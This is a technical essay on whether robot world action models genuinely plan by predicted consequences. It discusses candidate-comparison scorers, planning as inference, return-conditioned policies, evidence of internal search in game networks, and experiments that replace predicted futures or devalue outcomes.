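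Suppose the robot has three ways of reaching for the mug, A, B and C, with predicted chances of success of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. If S is the predicted chance of success, the robot picks B. If an experimenter lowers the prediction for B to 0.2 and changes nothing else, a consequence-sensitive planner switches to C. If the experimenter raises A to 0.8 instead, the planner switches to A. Lowering B only to 0.65 should not change the choice, since B is still the best. An experiment that makes too small a change can therefore fail to detect a working planner.

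To test the value condition, suppose the predictor also gives each route a chance of spilling the water: none for A, 0.3 for B and 0.05 for C. Let S be the chance of success minus w times the chance of a spill, where w measures how bad a spill is. In this table, w changes from row to row while the predictions stay the same.

| Spill penalty w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
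| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | C |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.35 | A |

The words "in the right direction" rule out systems that react to a changed prediction in some other way. If someone replaced DreamZero's video of a clean reach with one of a spill, the robot would tend to carry out the spill, whereas a planner that predicted a spill on its preferred route would pick another.

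Neither condition requires the predictions to be true. If the real chances of success are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, a planner using the original predictions still picks B. Its regret, the difference in chance of success between the best available action and the chosen one, is 0.3. This is still planning, though it is done badly. Whether video models predict well enough to make this kind of planning worthwhile is a separate question.

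Deep Visual Foresight and V-JEPA 2-AC meet the prediction and value conditions more or less by construction, because their code selects actions by comparing the scores of predicted outcomes. To test this in V-JEPA 2-AC, an experimenter has to corrupt the predictions for every sample that takes the same route. If only one of the 800 samples is corrupted, the search will use a neighbouring sample with almost the same movement. The random numbers should also be the same in the runs with and without this change.

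Removing prediction from a system altogether is a cruder test. *EmbodiedSkills* reports that without training the model to predict future consequences, success fell from 36.7% to 33.8%, slightly below the rate without any selection. This suggests that learning to predict helped the selection. It doesn't show that the system would have rejected a particular candidate if its predicted outcome had been worse, because the training could also have improved the model's features in general.

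### Comparisons that consequences don't decide

Candidate comparison can fall short of consequence-sensitive planning in at least four ways.

**The scorer rewards how plausible the video looks.** The predictions influence the choice, but not toward actions that succeed. A sharp, realistic video of the glass falling over gets a better score than a blurry video of a clean reach. Yuan and colleagues tested many such scorers on Cosmos Policy, with 1,200 simulated trials for each. Executing a single sample succeeded in 65.9% of trials. Choosing among four candidates gave 66.1% with one measure of image sharpness, 65.7% with a measure of aesthetic quality, and 64.3% with a model that judges whether a video obeys everyday physics. The best visual measure, which checks that the background stays consistent, gave 66.7%, a gain of 0.8 points with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to +3.2.

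Plausibility has some value as a signal. A garbled video may be a sign that the action is unusual and the model can't predict its effect. If so, a scorer that penalises garbled videos will favour typical actions. That is sensible in a familiar scene, but wrong when the typical action is a left-hand reach and there is now a glass in the way.

**The predictor gives the same future for every action.** If the model predicts the same clean reach for both routes to the mug, the scores tie, and the choice depends on something else, such as the order of the list or a separate penalty for long movements. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) measures how much worse the ranking becomes in this case. Its model, TabWM, ranks action sequences by their predicted effects and a penalty for acting. The rank correlation was 0.622 with the full model (1 would be a perfect ranking). When the researchers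 made the model predict no change for any action, only the penalty could separate the candidates, and the correlation fell to 0.345.

The two conditions don't rule out this case. If an experimenter replaced one of the identical predictions by hand, the choice would change, so the scorer and the selection rule are working properly. The problem is that f doesn't depend on the action. The definition must therefore also require f to predict what each action would do, with different outputs for actions whose effects differ. A scorer that is too coarse also produces ties. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, one score from a vision-language model was identical for all four candidates in 60% of decisions, and another was identical in 79%. In those cases, the system executed the first candidate by default.

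**The scorer does not use the predicted outcome.** Many robot systems use a learned value function Q(o, a), which takes the present scene and a proposed action and outputs a score for how well things are likely to go. A system could generate a video for each candidate action and still choose by Q alone. Changing the videos would then not affect its choice, so the prediction condition fails.

Q can also be seen as a prediction of consequences. If left-hand reaches led to spills in the training data, Q will have learned to give them low values, and the robot will avoid the glass. Such a system may behave very well. But Q merges what will happen and how bad it is into a single number, so developers can't change one without the other. If the owner decides that spills matter five times as much, they have to train Q again, whereas a planner with separate parts only needs a new value of w. The value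 condition tests for this separation. The surveys make a similar distinction. Wang and colleagues include a critic (a model that rates actions or states) only if it evaluates predicted transitions, imagined trajectories or the model's uncertainty, and not just the present observation. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* doesn't count a reward or value function as a world model on its own.

**All the proposals are nearly the same.** Even with an accurate predictor and a sensible scorer, a system gains little from comparing candidates if they are all right-hand reaches that differ by a few millimetres. The robot does almost exactly what it would have done without the comparison. Such a system meets both conditions in principle, since a big enough change in one prediction would change the choice, but the predicted consequences only decide between nearly identical movements.

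The choice among candidate actions often appears to make no difference to whether the robot succeeds. Yuan and colleagues took 48 moments from simulated runs of Cosmos Policy, drew 16 candidates at each, and executed every one from the same starting state. Some candidates led to success and others to failure at only six of the 48 moments. At the other 42, the choice couldn't have affected whether the robot completed the task. The sample was small, covering four tasks and only the first few decisions of each run, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. A planner needs candidates with different outcomes, but picking candidates whose movements were further apart didn't help, because different movements often led to the same result.

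A robot with a poor scorer needs a better scorer, but a robot with sixteen identical proposals needs a better source of proposals, and its predictor may be fine. We can't tell from a success rate alone which repair a robot needs, or whether predicted consequences decide its actions at all. Several of these faults can leave a system performing about as well as the policy that proposes its actions, and a system that chooses by a good Q may clearly outperform that policy without using its predicted outcomes.

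### How recent surveys draw the lines

Researchers use "planning" for several of these methods. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) connects planning with simulating possible futures and evaluating alternative action sequences, which amounts to comparing candidates with a predictor. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly. Its "action-guided" planning proposes actions, predicts a video for each and evaluates the results. Its "action-free" planning generates a video from a text instruction, without first proposing actions, and uses the frames as subgoals. UniPi works much like this, and by the definitions used here it's a future-conditioned policy.

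*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* calls a system an "explicit predictive planner" if it hands a predicted subgoal, path or other plan to a separate module that carries it out. The label depends on whether the prediction is exposed, so a system that generates a single future can qualify. The survey classifies best-of-N and search separately, as ways of using a world model as "infrastructure". A reader who looks only under "planners" would therefore miss many of the systems that compare consequences.

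In *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of a prediction matters less than "whether the predicted consequence constrains action". They argue that a risk score or an estimate of contact can be as useful as a video if it changes what the system does next. They define a WAM more narrowly than usual, as a model that predicts the outcomes of candidate actions, and note that not all existing systems fit this definition.

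The definition used here also excludes predictions that don't influence the action, and it doesn't require the prediction to be a video. But "constrains" can describe two opposite relations between prediction and action. When DreamZero generated a video of the robot passing a marker from hand to hand, the video strongly constrained the action, since the robot did exactly that. The predicted future came first, and the action followed from it. In consequence-sensitive planning, the proposed action comes first, and its predicted future determines whether the robot carries it out.

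The closest match is Wang and colleagues' notion of an "actionable" world model, which also has two requirements. Write D for the part of the system that makes the decision, h for what it has observed so far, p for the world model and U for how well things turn out. The model is actionable if

D(h, p) ≠ D(h, ∅) and E[U(D(h, p))] > E[U(D(h, ∅))]

where ∅ means that the system has no predictions to work with. In words, having the model must change the decision, and on average the decision must get better, with the same controller and the same amount of computation.

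This test compares a system with its predictions to the same system without them, while the prediction condition changes only one candidate's predicted outcome. The test also covers more uses of a model. If predicting video during training gives a policy better features, the model can be actionable even though the robot never compares two actions. The test also requires better performance, which consequence-sensitive planning does not. A planner with a poor predictor can choose strictly by predicted consequences and do worse than the policy that proposed its actions.

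## Whether acting on a single prediction can amount to planning

A future-conditioned policy has no list of candidate actions, but it might still plan. One argument is that drawing a single action from the right probability distribution achieves the same result as comparing several actions. Another is that a large network may compare alternatives in its internal activations, where reading the program's code would not reveal it.

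### Planning as inference

Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, start from a decision-maker whose model assigns a probability to every combination of actions, outcomes and rewards. The decision-maker could use this model to try out one action sequence after another. It could also assume that it will be rewarded, and work out which actions make that assumption most plausible. Applied to a robot policy, the argument runs as follows:

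1. The policy's model has learned the joint distribution of actions and outcomes in a scene, including whether the task succeeded.
2. The rules of probability allow conditioning that distribution on success.
3. Conditioning makes an action more likely if it tends to succeed and less likely if it tends to fail.
4. A single draw from the conditioned distribution is therefore an action chosen for its consequences, even though the system never generated an alternative.

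The third premise is Bayes' rule:

p(a | o, success) = p(a | o) · p(success | o, a) / p(success | o)

The formula multiplies each action's share among the demonstrators by how often that action succeeds. In the mug example, ten of the 100 reaches took the left-hand route, and all ten ended in a spill. If a spill counts as failure, that route's share falls to zero and every sampled action takes the right-hand route. The formula also responds to a change in consequences, since the left-hand route's share would rise from zero to 10% if that route became safe.

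Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works this out for sequences of actions. At each time step t there is a yes-or-no variable O_t, which is true with probability exp(r(s_t, a_t)), where r is the reward (zero or negative) for taking action a_t in state s_t. Conditioning on all of these variables being true gives each trajectory τ the probability

p(τ | O) ∝ [ p(s₁) ∏ p(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) ] · exp( Σ r(s_t, a_t) )

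The part in square brackets measures how likely the world is to respond this way to these actions. If outcomes are certain, it is the same for every trajectory that can happen from a given starting state, so the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward, and finding it is ordinary planning. A random draw favors trajectories with higher rewards but doesn't always pick the best one. If the only two possible trajectories have total rewards of −1 and −3, it picks the better one 88% of the time.

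So the argument holds up well when each action has one certain result.

### When success depends on luck

Now suppose the demonstrators can either reach quickly past the glass or slowly around it. Ninety of them take the quick reach, which works half the time, and ten take the slow one, which works nine times in ten. That gives 45 successes from quick reaches and nine from slow ones:

p(quick | success) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.54 = 0.83

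A policy that samples its action conditional on success therefore chooses the gamble 83% of the time. A planner compares the two actions' chances of success, 0.5 for the gamble and 0.9 for the slow reach, and always chooses the slow reach.

| How the robot picks its action | Quick reaches | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrators | 90% | 54% |
| Draw an action conditional on success | 83% | 57% |
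| Take the most common action among the successes | 100% | 50% |
| Draw conditional on success, from data with both actions equally common | 36% | 76% |
| Take the action with the higher chance of success | 0% | 90% |

Conditioning on success barely improves on imitation here because the gamble was so common in the data. Even when both actions are equally common, the robot still gambles 36% of the time, because it chooses each action in proportion to its success rate instead of always choosing the better one.

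The problem gets worse when some failures are much more serious than others. Levine shows that conditioning on success means valuing an action at r + log E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the state that follows and E is the average over what might happen. A planner would use r + E[V]. Suppose the quick reach ends well half the time (value 0) and breaks the glass half the time (value −10), while the slow reach always has value −2. The quick reach has an average value of −5, so a planner chooses the slow one. Under the other formula, the quick reach has value log(0.5 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰) = −0.69, so it is chosen instead. The result would still be −0.69 if breaking the glass had value −1,000, so beyond a certain point, making the breakage worse no longer affects the choice.

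Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking. Conditioning on success changes the model of the world as well as the choice of action, because the quick reach never touches the glass in the recordings that ended well. A robot that relies on the conditioned model acts as if it had some control over chance events.

One way to repair the argument, from Botvinick and Toussaint, is to repeat the inference, using each result as the starting habit for the next round. They state that this converges to the best policy. In the example, the share of quick reaches falls from 90% to 83%, 74%, 61% and 46% over four rounds, and to about 2% after ten. Another repair, from Levine, is to hold the model of the world fixed so that conditioning can change only the actions, which restores the ordinary average, r + E[V].

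Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. Planning means finding the policy with the best average over outcomes, whereas the usual conditioning sums over both actions and outcomes. They find that the types of inference used in earlier work are adequate only where chance plays a small part. One of these picks the single most probable good trajectory. Suppose a slow reach can succeed in ten slightly different ways, each with a probability of 9%, while a quick reach can succeed in only one way, with a probability of 50%. This method picks the quick reach, even though the slow one succeeds 90% of the time.

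These repairs preserve the idea that planning is inference, but they don't extend it to a policy that samples only once. Each requires knowing how often an action fails as well as how often it succeeds, and then either maximising over policies or repeatedly reweighting the actions. The fourth premise of the argument is therefore false in general.

### Conditioning and intervening

In the gamble, the model had the right success rate for each action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the model doesn't. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

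In these recordings, opening box 1 always reveals a prize, and so does opening box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the robot opens, although a robot that picks a box without the expert's knowledge will find the prize only half the time. Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The left-hand expression describes what tends to follow when someone is observed taking action a. The expression with do(a) describes what follows when the action is set from outside, so the action carries no information about why a person might have chosen it. A robot needs the second expression to choose its own action.

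Searching over actions wouldn't help. A system that compared both boxes would predict a prize in each and have no basis for choosing between them. Conditioning on success doesn't help either because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, choosing a goal is itself an action, and conditioning on it leads the model to a false conclusion about the hidden facts. The same mistake can build up during a task. If demonstrators went left only when the glass stood well back, a robot that happens to start moving left may treat its own movement as evidence that the glass is out of the way.

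Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the system's past actions as interventions and only its observations as evidence. They show that supervised learning can teach a model to do this with counterfactual error signals. They also note that the problem shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. In the mug example, a second camera that showed how far back the glass stood would remove the problem.

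### Policies that ask for a high score

Researchers have tested a method very close to planning as inference, called return-conditioned learning. A network learns to predict each recorded action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward collected over the rest of the recording. At run time, the user specifies a high return and the system executes the predicted action. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer.

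*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling task to show how this can fail. One of its three actions always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one sometimes pays 1. The training data contains each action equally often. A third of the recordings with a return of 1 come from that gamble, which has an average return of −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore averages −2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = −0.17, no matter how much data it has. In the experiment, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs.

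They also prove, more generally, that a policy of this kind can reach a goal reliably only if knowing that a recording reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The goal of taking the safe action meets this condition, but the goal of winning the gamble does not, because knowing that a recording won also reveals how the dice fell.

Their fix, ESPER, is based on this condition. A network sorts the recordings into groups, and its training penalises any grouping that helps predict the environment's next response. ESPER then labels every recording with the average return of its group and trains a policy on those averages. In the mug example, the quick reaches would get the label 0.5 and the slow ones 0.9, so asking for 0.9 would produce a slow reach. ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 on the gambling task. On Connect Four against an opponent that plays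 partly at random, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, ask how much chance the method can tolerate. If outcomes are fully deterministic and the data contains the best possible return, asking for that return gives an optimal policy, given enough data. Otherwise, the gap between the return the user asks for and the average return the policy achieves is at most

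ε (1/α + 2) H²

where ε is the chance that an action has an unusual result, α is how often the requested return occurs in the data, and H is the number of steps. If ε is 1%, α is 10% and H is 10, the formula gives 12. Each step pays at most 1, so no policy could be off by more than 10, and the guarantee says nothing.

One of their counterexamples is almost deterministic. With ε set to 1%, one action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while the other succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Both actions therefore account for the same number of successes in the data. A policy conditioned on success takes each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of trials, though always taking the first would succeed in 99%. Conditioning on a different return doesn't solve this.

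### What a WAM conditions on

A WAM samples video and actions given the camera images, the robot's state and the instruction. The formula for this in *EVO-WAM* (2026) has no term for success, so the sampling isn't conditioned on a high score.

Removing failed recordings before training brings a WAM closer to what the argument describes, because it amounts to one round of conditioning on success. In the gamble example, 54 recordings would remain, 45 of them quick reaches. A WAM that fitted them perfectly would make the quick reach 83% of the time. Developers could add more rounds by letting the robot practise, keeping its successes and training again. That would probably produce much better habits, but all the weighing of outcomes would happen during training, and developers would have to repeat the process if a new danger appeared on the table.

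*GreenWAM* (2026) illustrates what happens without a test for success at run time. Its researchers decoded the video that their policy generated while it acted in RoboTwin, the simulated two-armed benchmark. In one failed episode, the robot had to arrange blocks and left them in the wrong order. The predicted video had already shown this order, and the robot carried out the movement anyway. The researchers picked this episode as an example, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. In another failure they show, the predicted scene drifted away from the actual one.

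The argument from inference is most convincing for simple tabletop tasks, where the same movement usually has the same result. In these tasks, a WAM trained only on successes may act much like a planner that chooses among the demonstrated movements. Paster and colleagues point out that most of the usual benchmarks for return-conditioned learning were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. The same could well be true of LIBERO. Outcomes in real kitchens look more random to a robot, partly because its camera can't show causes such as how slippery a glass is.

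### Search inside a network

The other argument doesn't depend on probability theory. It begins with the claim that planning is a kind of computation, and that a comparison in a network's activations counts as much as one in a visible loop. This seems right, because the prediction and value conditions require a choice to respond to predicted outcomes and to how the system values them, but don't require the comparison to happen in any particular place.

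The next premise is that training can produce such a computation without anyone designing it. Three studies of game-playing networks support this. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a network by trial and error on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in search or model of the rules, but it could update its memory several times before each move. It solved more of the hard puzzles when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. Extra time would not improve a fixed table of responses, so this suggested that the network was using the added steps for useful computation.

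Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of a network of the same design. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe read the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another read the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, these directions formed a route that the network had not yet carried out. The routes grew and changed as the network kept computing, and some that ran into obstacles were replaced by others. The researchers then altered the activations to encode a different route, and the network's moves tended to follow it.

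This is good evidence that an internal plan controls the moves. But as with replacing DreamZero's video, the fact that the network follows a substituted plan doesn't show that it would reject one with a bad outcome. The routes that changed after meeting an obstacle come closer to showing that.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its usual search switched off. In selected puzzles, they replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. The network's choice of current move was unusually sensitive to replacements on the square of a move it would make later. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The study tested whether the network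 looks ahead along one line, but not whether it compares several. A policy that acts on a single predicted future also looks ahead along one line, so this finding does not settle whether WAMs plan.

### A model that draws its alternatives

A network can also compare futures explicitly. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a 14-billion-parameter model that produces text and images. Agima proposes an action in text, draws the result, and uses the picture to decide what to do next. One version follows a single plan. Another tries a different move at selected points and rejects it if the picture looks bad. A third writes out two complete plans and compares them before acting.

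Agima learned to compare plans by copying written comparisons from training examples that came from a conventional planner. For the two-plan version of Sokoban, one plan was a solver's solution. The other started with a different push and then followed the best continuation a breadth-first search could find. The search also labelled each plan as solved, unfinished or stuck.

After training on two-box puzzles, the single-plan version nevertheless solved 40% of four-box puzzles while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version of the same model trained on the same solutions, but without pictures, solved 2%. The researchers also replaced the model's pictures at run time. With blank pictures, the success rate fell from 40% to 1%, and with correct ones it rose to 43%. In a Pacman game, the rate was 37% with the model's own pictures, 0% with blank ones and 81% with correct ones.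 The gain from correct pictures is more informative than the drop from blank ones, because blank pictures might confuse a model that never saw them in training. These tests show that the single-plan version's actions depend on the future it predicts, even though it doesn't compare alternative plans.

The evidence that comparing plans helps comes from the two-plan version. The researchers built Pacman levels in which eating the nearest food first always ends in capture. On one set of these levels, comparing two plans raised the success rate from 22% to 54%. Comparing plans also helped in Sokoban puzzles with two or three boxes and hidden dead ends, but with four boxes the success rate fell from 27% to 24%.

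After further training that rewarded only solving the puzzle, the two-plan version began to write a single plan, judge the predicted result, and write another only if it judged that the first would fail. It wrote a second plan in 22% to 37% of test puzzles, depending on the type of puzzle, down from about 80% before this training. When the researchers carried out the rejected first plans, at least 95% of them failed. So a bad predicted outcome seems to lead Agima to look for another action, as a planner should.

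Agima shows that one network can propose actions, predict their outcomes and evaluate them without an external search program. But its tasks are three grid games and a simulation of pushing a T-shaped block, and its developers trained it specifically to write out alternatives. A typical WAM is not trained this way, and its control cycle has no step for rejecting a predicted future and generating another.

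### Copying a planner

A network can also make the same choices as a planner without planning. Suppose a planner solves a million versions of the mug task, and a network learns to predict its choices. The network might learn the rule "if there is a glass on the left, go right". It would behave exactly like the planner in every familiar scene, without predicting a spill. But if someone glued the glass to the table, the planner could take the shorter left-hand route as soon as its model included the glue, while the network would keep going right.

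The version of Agima without pictures looks like a case of this. It learned from a solver's moves, and it failed almost completely once there were more boxes. But a low score on harder puzzles doesn't prove that a network only copies, since the network may search badly or not far enough ahead. Learning from a planner's output doesn't prove it either. Leela's network learned largely by imitating the results of a tree search, and Jenner and colleagues still found signs of look-ahead in it. When a network is trained to copy a good planner across very many positions, learning part of the planner's method may be easier than memorising its answers.

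The same reasoning applies to WAMs, because the people who demonstrated the tasks did plan. A WAM might reproduce their detours around the glass by recognising the kind of scene, or it might have learned to predict the spill. If it was trained on a few hundred demonstrations in similar kitchens, recognising the scene is probably enough to keep the training error low. A Sokoban network, by contrast, faces a new puzzle every time and gets its largest reward only for solving it.

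### No one seems to have found search in a WAM

No published study appears to have looked for internal search in a WAM. The closest work is *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026), in which Hong, Skifstad and colleagues studied how three WAMs (Cosmos Policy, LingBot-VA and DiT4DiT) internally represent disturbances that make them fail. The disturbances were a moved camera, a changed starting position of the gripper, and visual noise. On ten LIBERO tasks, the researchers recorded activations with and without each disturbance, reduced them to three dimensions, and checked whether a plane could separate the two groups.

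In Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, activations with and without a disturbance could often be told apart, while in LingBot-VA they mostly overlapped. Hong and colleagues made the first two models more robust without retraining them by pushing the activations back towards their undisturbed values. Researchers can therefore read and change at least some of what these networks represent. The same tools might be able to detect a prediction about a route the robot doesn't take, but Hong and colleagues didn't look for such predictions. They note that there is little interpretability work on large robot models, and that most of it is on VLAs.

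Work on world models in general has a similar gap. *RolloutFaith* (2026) reviews existing tests of these models' internal workings and behaviour, and none of the tests it describes checks for a comparison between possible actions. Some check whether a model represents facts about its environment or tracks things that are out of view. Others check whether its predictions match the commanded actions, or whether a change in the environment has the same effect in the prediction as in reality.

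A WAM could therefore still search internally. A network with billions of parameters is large enough to do so, and some WAMs work even when the future frames contain only noise, so whatever they compute about the future must be in their activations. But the evidence from games comes from networks that learned from rewards or from the results of a search, on problems where looking ahead helps at almost every move. A WAM learns to match recorded videos and movements, and it can often do that well by continuing the most familiar pattern.

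## Experiments that tell the two apart

Internal search is hard to rule out by inspecting a network, but an experiment can show what a robot's choices depend on. The experimenter changes one thing, such as the predicted future or the penalty for a spill, and records whether the robot acts differently.

In the kitchen table example, suppose a full glass stands beside the left-hand route to the mug. That route is shorter, but most demonstrators went right. The robot might be running a future-conditioned policy, a consequence-sensitive planner (planner for short) or a comparer that ignores consequences. The comparer proposes several reaches and predicts a video for each, then picks a reach by a rule that doesn't use the videos, such as choosing the most typical movement. All three may go right under ordinary conditions, so the tests introduce changes that would make them behave differently.

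### Changing the predicted future

The simplest test removes the predicted future at run time and keeps the trained network, the scene, the instruction and the random numbers the same. The comparer's choice shouldn't change, because its rule never used the videos. The future-conditioned policy loses an input that its commands depend on, so its actions should change and will probably get worse. But a planner also gets worse, because it has nothing left to score and falls back on the action its proposer suggests most often. So removal can show that the action depends on the predicted future, but not whether the policy plans with that prediction or only acts on it.

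Another option is to damage the predicted future by degrees. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways to WAMs whose actions can draw on the generated video. The first damages the video's content by mixing noise into the compressed future frames at strengths of 10%, 25% and 50%, while preserving the average and spread of their values. The second damages the video's order by swapping the two parts of the predicted future, so that later events come first. Using both helps to show what the actions depend on.

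Corrupting the predicted video has the same weakness as removing it, because it can harm both kinds of policy. A policy that derives its movement from the damaged video moves badly, and a planner that scores damaged videos chooses badly. If one option scores far higher than the rest, the noise may not change the planner's choice.

Replacing the predicted future is more informative than removing or corrupting it. The replacement is just as sharp and coherent but ends badly, such as a video in which the arm reaches left and knocks over the glass. A future-conditioned policy should still reach left, because inverse dynamics converts the motion in the video into commands regardless of what happens to the glass. In their tutorial, Zhang and colleagues similarly expect that accidental errors in a predicted subgoal may pass into the actions. A planner should reach right, because it uses the video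 as a forecast of what reaching left would cause. Removal and corruption make both systems worse, whereas replacement should send their arms in opposite directions. Replacement also exposes a scorer that rewards only realism, since the substitute video is as realistic as the original.

Comparing two videos is a better test than showing one bad video, since an arm that hesitates may only be reacting to a strange input. The arm moves left in exactly the same way in both videos, but the glass stays upright in one and falls in the other. The future-conditioned policy should go left both times. The planner should go left if the glass stays upright, because that route is shorter, and go right if it falls. To count as a rejection, the robot must also reach the mug by the other route, or stop if the system has an explicit option to stop, rather than flail.

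With a planner, the experimenter has to attach the substitute video to every left-hand candidate without changing the commands, and leave the right-hand candidates as they are.

Suitable videos can be recorded at the real table. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a robot executes several alternative actions from the same starting state, and researchers carefully reset the scene between actions and compare the real outcomes with the predicted ones. These recordings would include left-hand reaches with and without a spill. A video model can also generate suitable videos. *EA-WM* (2026) kept the first frame of a block-hammering task but supplied the instruction and arm trajectory from a bottle-adjusting task. The predicted arm movement changed while the rest of the scene stayed largely the same. This was a single qualitative example, and because the instruction and trajectory changed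 together, it doesn't show which one changed the movement.

A WAM that denoises video and action together receives partly noised video at most steps, so inserting a finished clip may give it input unlike anything it received in training at that stage. The experimenter can add noise to the clip to match each step, as in training.

The bad ending must also fall within the period the video predicts. DreamZero's standard video covers 1.6 seconds, so a spill three seconds away would never appear. Some systems also have no video to replace. Simple-WAM, a design that Zhou and colleagues propose, runs its video network once on pure noise and never produces a clean clip. An experimenter would have to alter its activations instead, and it would be much harder to confirm that these represent a spill.

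For a system that compares candidates, a sensible first check is whether its predictions depend on the action at all. *CAER* (2026) measures this by giving a video model the same past frames and the same half-noised clip twice, once with the true action and once without it, and computing how much the output differs in each part of the picture. If the difference around the glass is close to zero during a reach that knocks it over, the model's prediction for the glass barely depends on the arm. The measure may miss some dependence because the half-noised clip comes from the real future and already contains traces of the action's effects.

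### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists have had a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these explanations by making the food unpleasant after training. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group.

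The procedure excludes several simpler explanations. Both groups acquired an aversion, so acquiring one can't explain the difference. The researchers changed the food's value away from the lever, so no rat learned that pressing itself led to something bad. They also tested the rats without food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that delivering it would have allowed new learning during the test. To press less from the start, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is now bad.

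In the robot version, the experimenter raises the penalty for spills after training and keeps the scene, the proposals and the predictions the same. The network's weights stay frozen, so the robot can't learn from the test trials. A planner that previously chose the left-hand route despite the risk of a spill should switch to the right at once. The future-conditioned policy, which has no scorer, and the comparer should behave as before. As a control, the experimenter can put the same penalty on an outcome that neither route causes, such as breaking a plate across the room. If the robot changes its route after that, it is not responding to the consequences of its reach.

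Using language to change the value makes the test harder to interpret. A policy may have learned to make slow, wide reaches when the instruction includes "be careful", just as it learned to reach for a mug when the instruction mentions one. It could then respond to "be careful, a spill would be serious" without predicting a spill. It's better to change the scorer directly. If the value can only be changed through text, the instruction should express a preference that none of the training demonstrations illustrated.

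The change also has to take effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if researchers fail to devalue an outcome properly, they can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Adams and Dickinson ran further tests to confirm that the two aversions were similarly strong. With a robot, the experimenter can give the scorer finished pictures of the table with and without a spill, and check that the new penalty lowers the spill's score by the right amount. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything about planning from an unchanged route.

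An animal can pass the test at one step of a task and fail it at another. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Rats given an illness-causing injection right after the sugar session performed the second action less often in the next day's test than rats injected six hours later. The timing of the injection didn't affect how often they performed the first action. In a further experiment, only rats that had tasted the sugar again before the test performed the first action less often.

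A robot could show a similar split for a different reason. If its scorer evaluates only one action chunk ahead, the robot may set off straight towards the glass and stop just short of it. Experimenters should therefore record both the arm's initial route and any later correction.

### Changing how the scene works

Even a robot that passes the value test may not work out consequences step by step. It could instead store how often each later situation tends to follow from the present one, then combine those stored figures with the current values. This is called a successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula, which in simplified form is

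V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward for being there. Suppose the stored M for "glass on its side" after starting a left-hand reach is 0.9. If the penalty for a spill rises from 1 to 5, the spill's contribution to the value immediately changes from −0.9 to −4.5. But if someone glues the glass to the table, the stored 0.9 stays the same until the robot learns from new reaches.

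Such a system can still be a planner by the definitions used here, because the stored figures are predictions about outcomes and changing them can change the choice. Its weakness is that the predictions can become outdated, which a test that changes how the scene works can reveal.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran a test of this kind on people. Participants learned two three-step sequences of pictures, each ending in a reward. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the links between the second and third pictures, and participants went through only the last two steps again. Finally, participants chose between the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the change. Someone who works through the sequence step by step should adjust equally well to both swaps, while someone who relies on stored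 figures of the kind described above should adjust only to the change in rewards. Participants adjusted to both, but more to the change in rewards, which suggests they used a mixture of the two methods.

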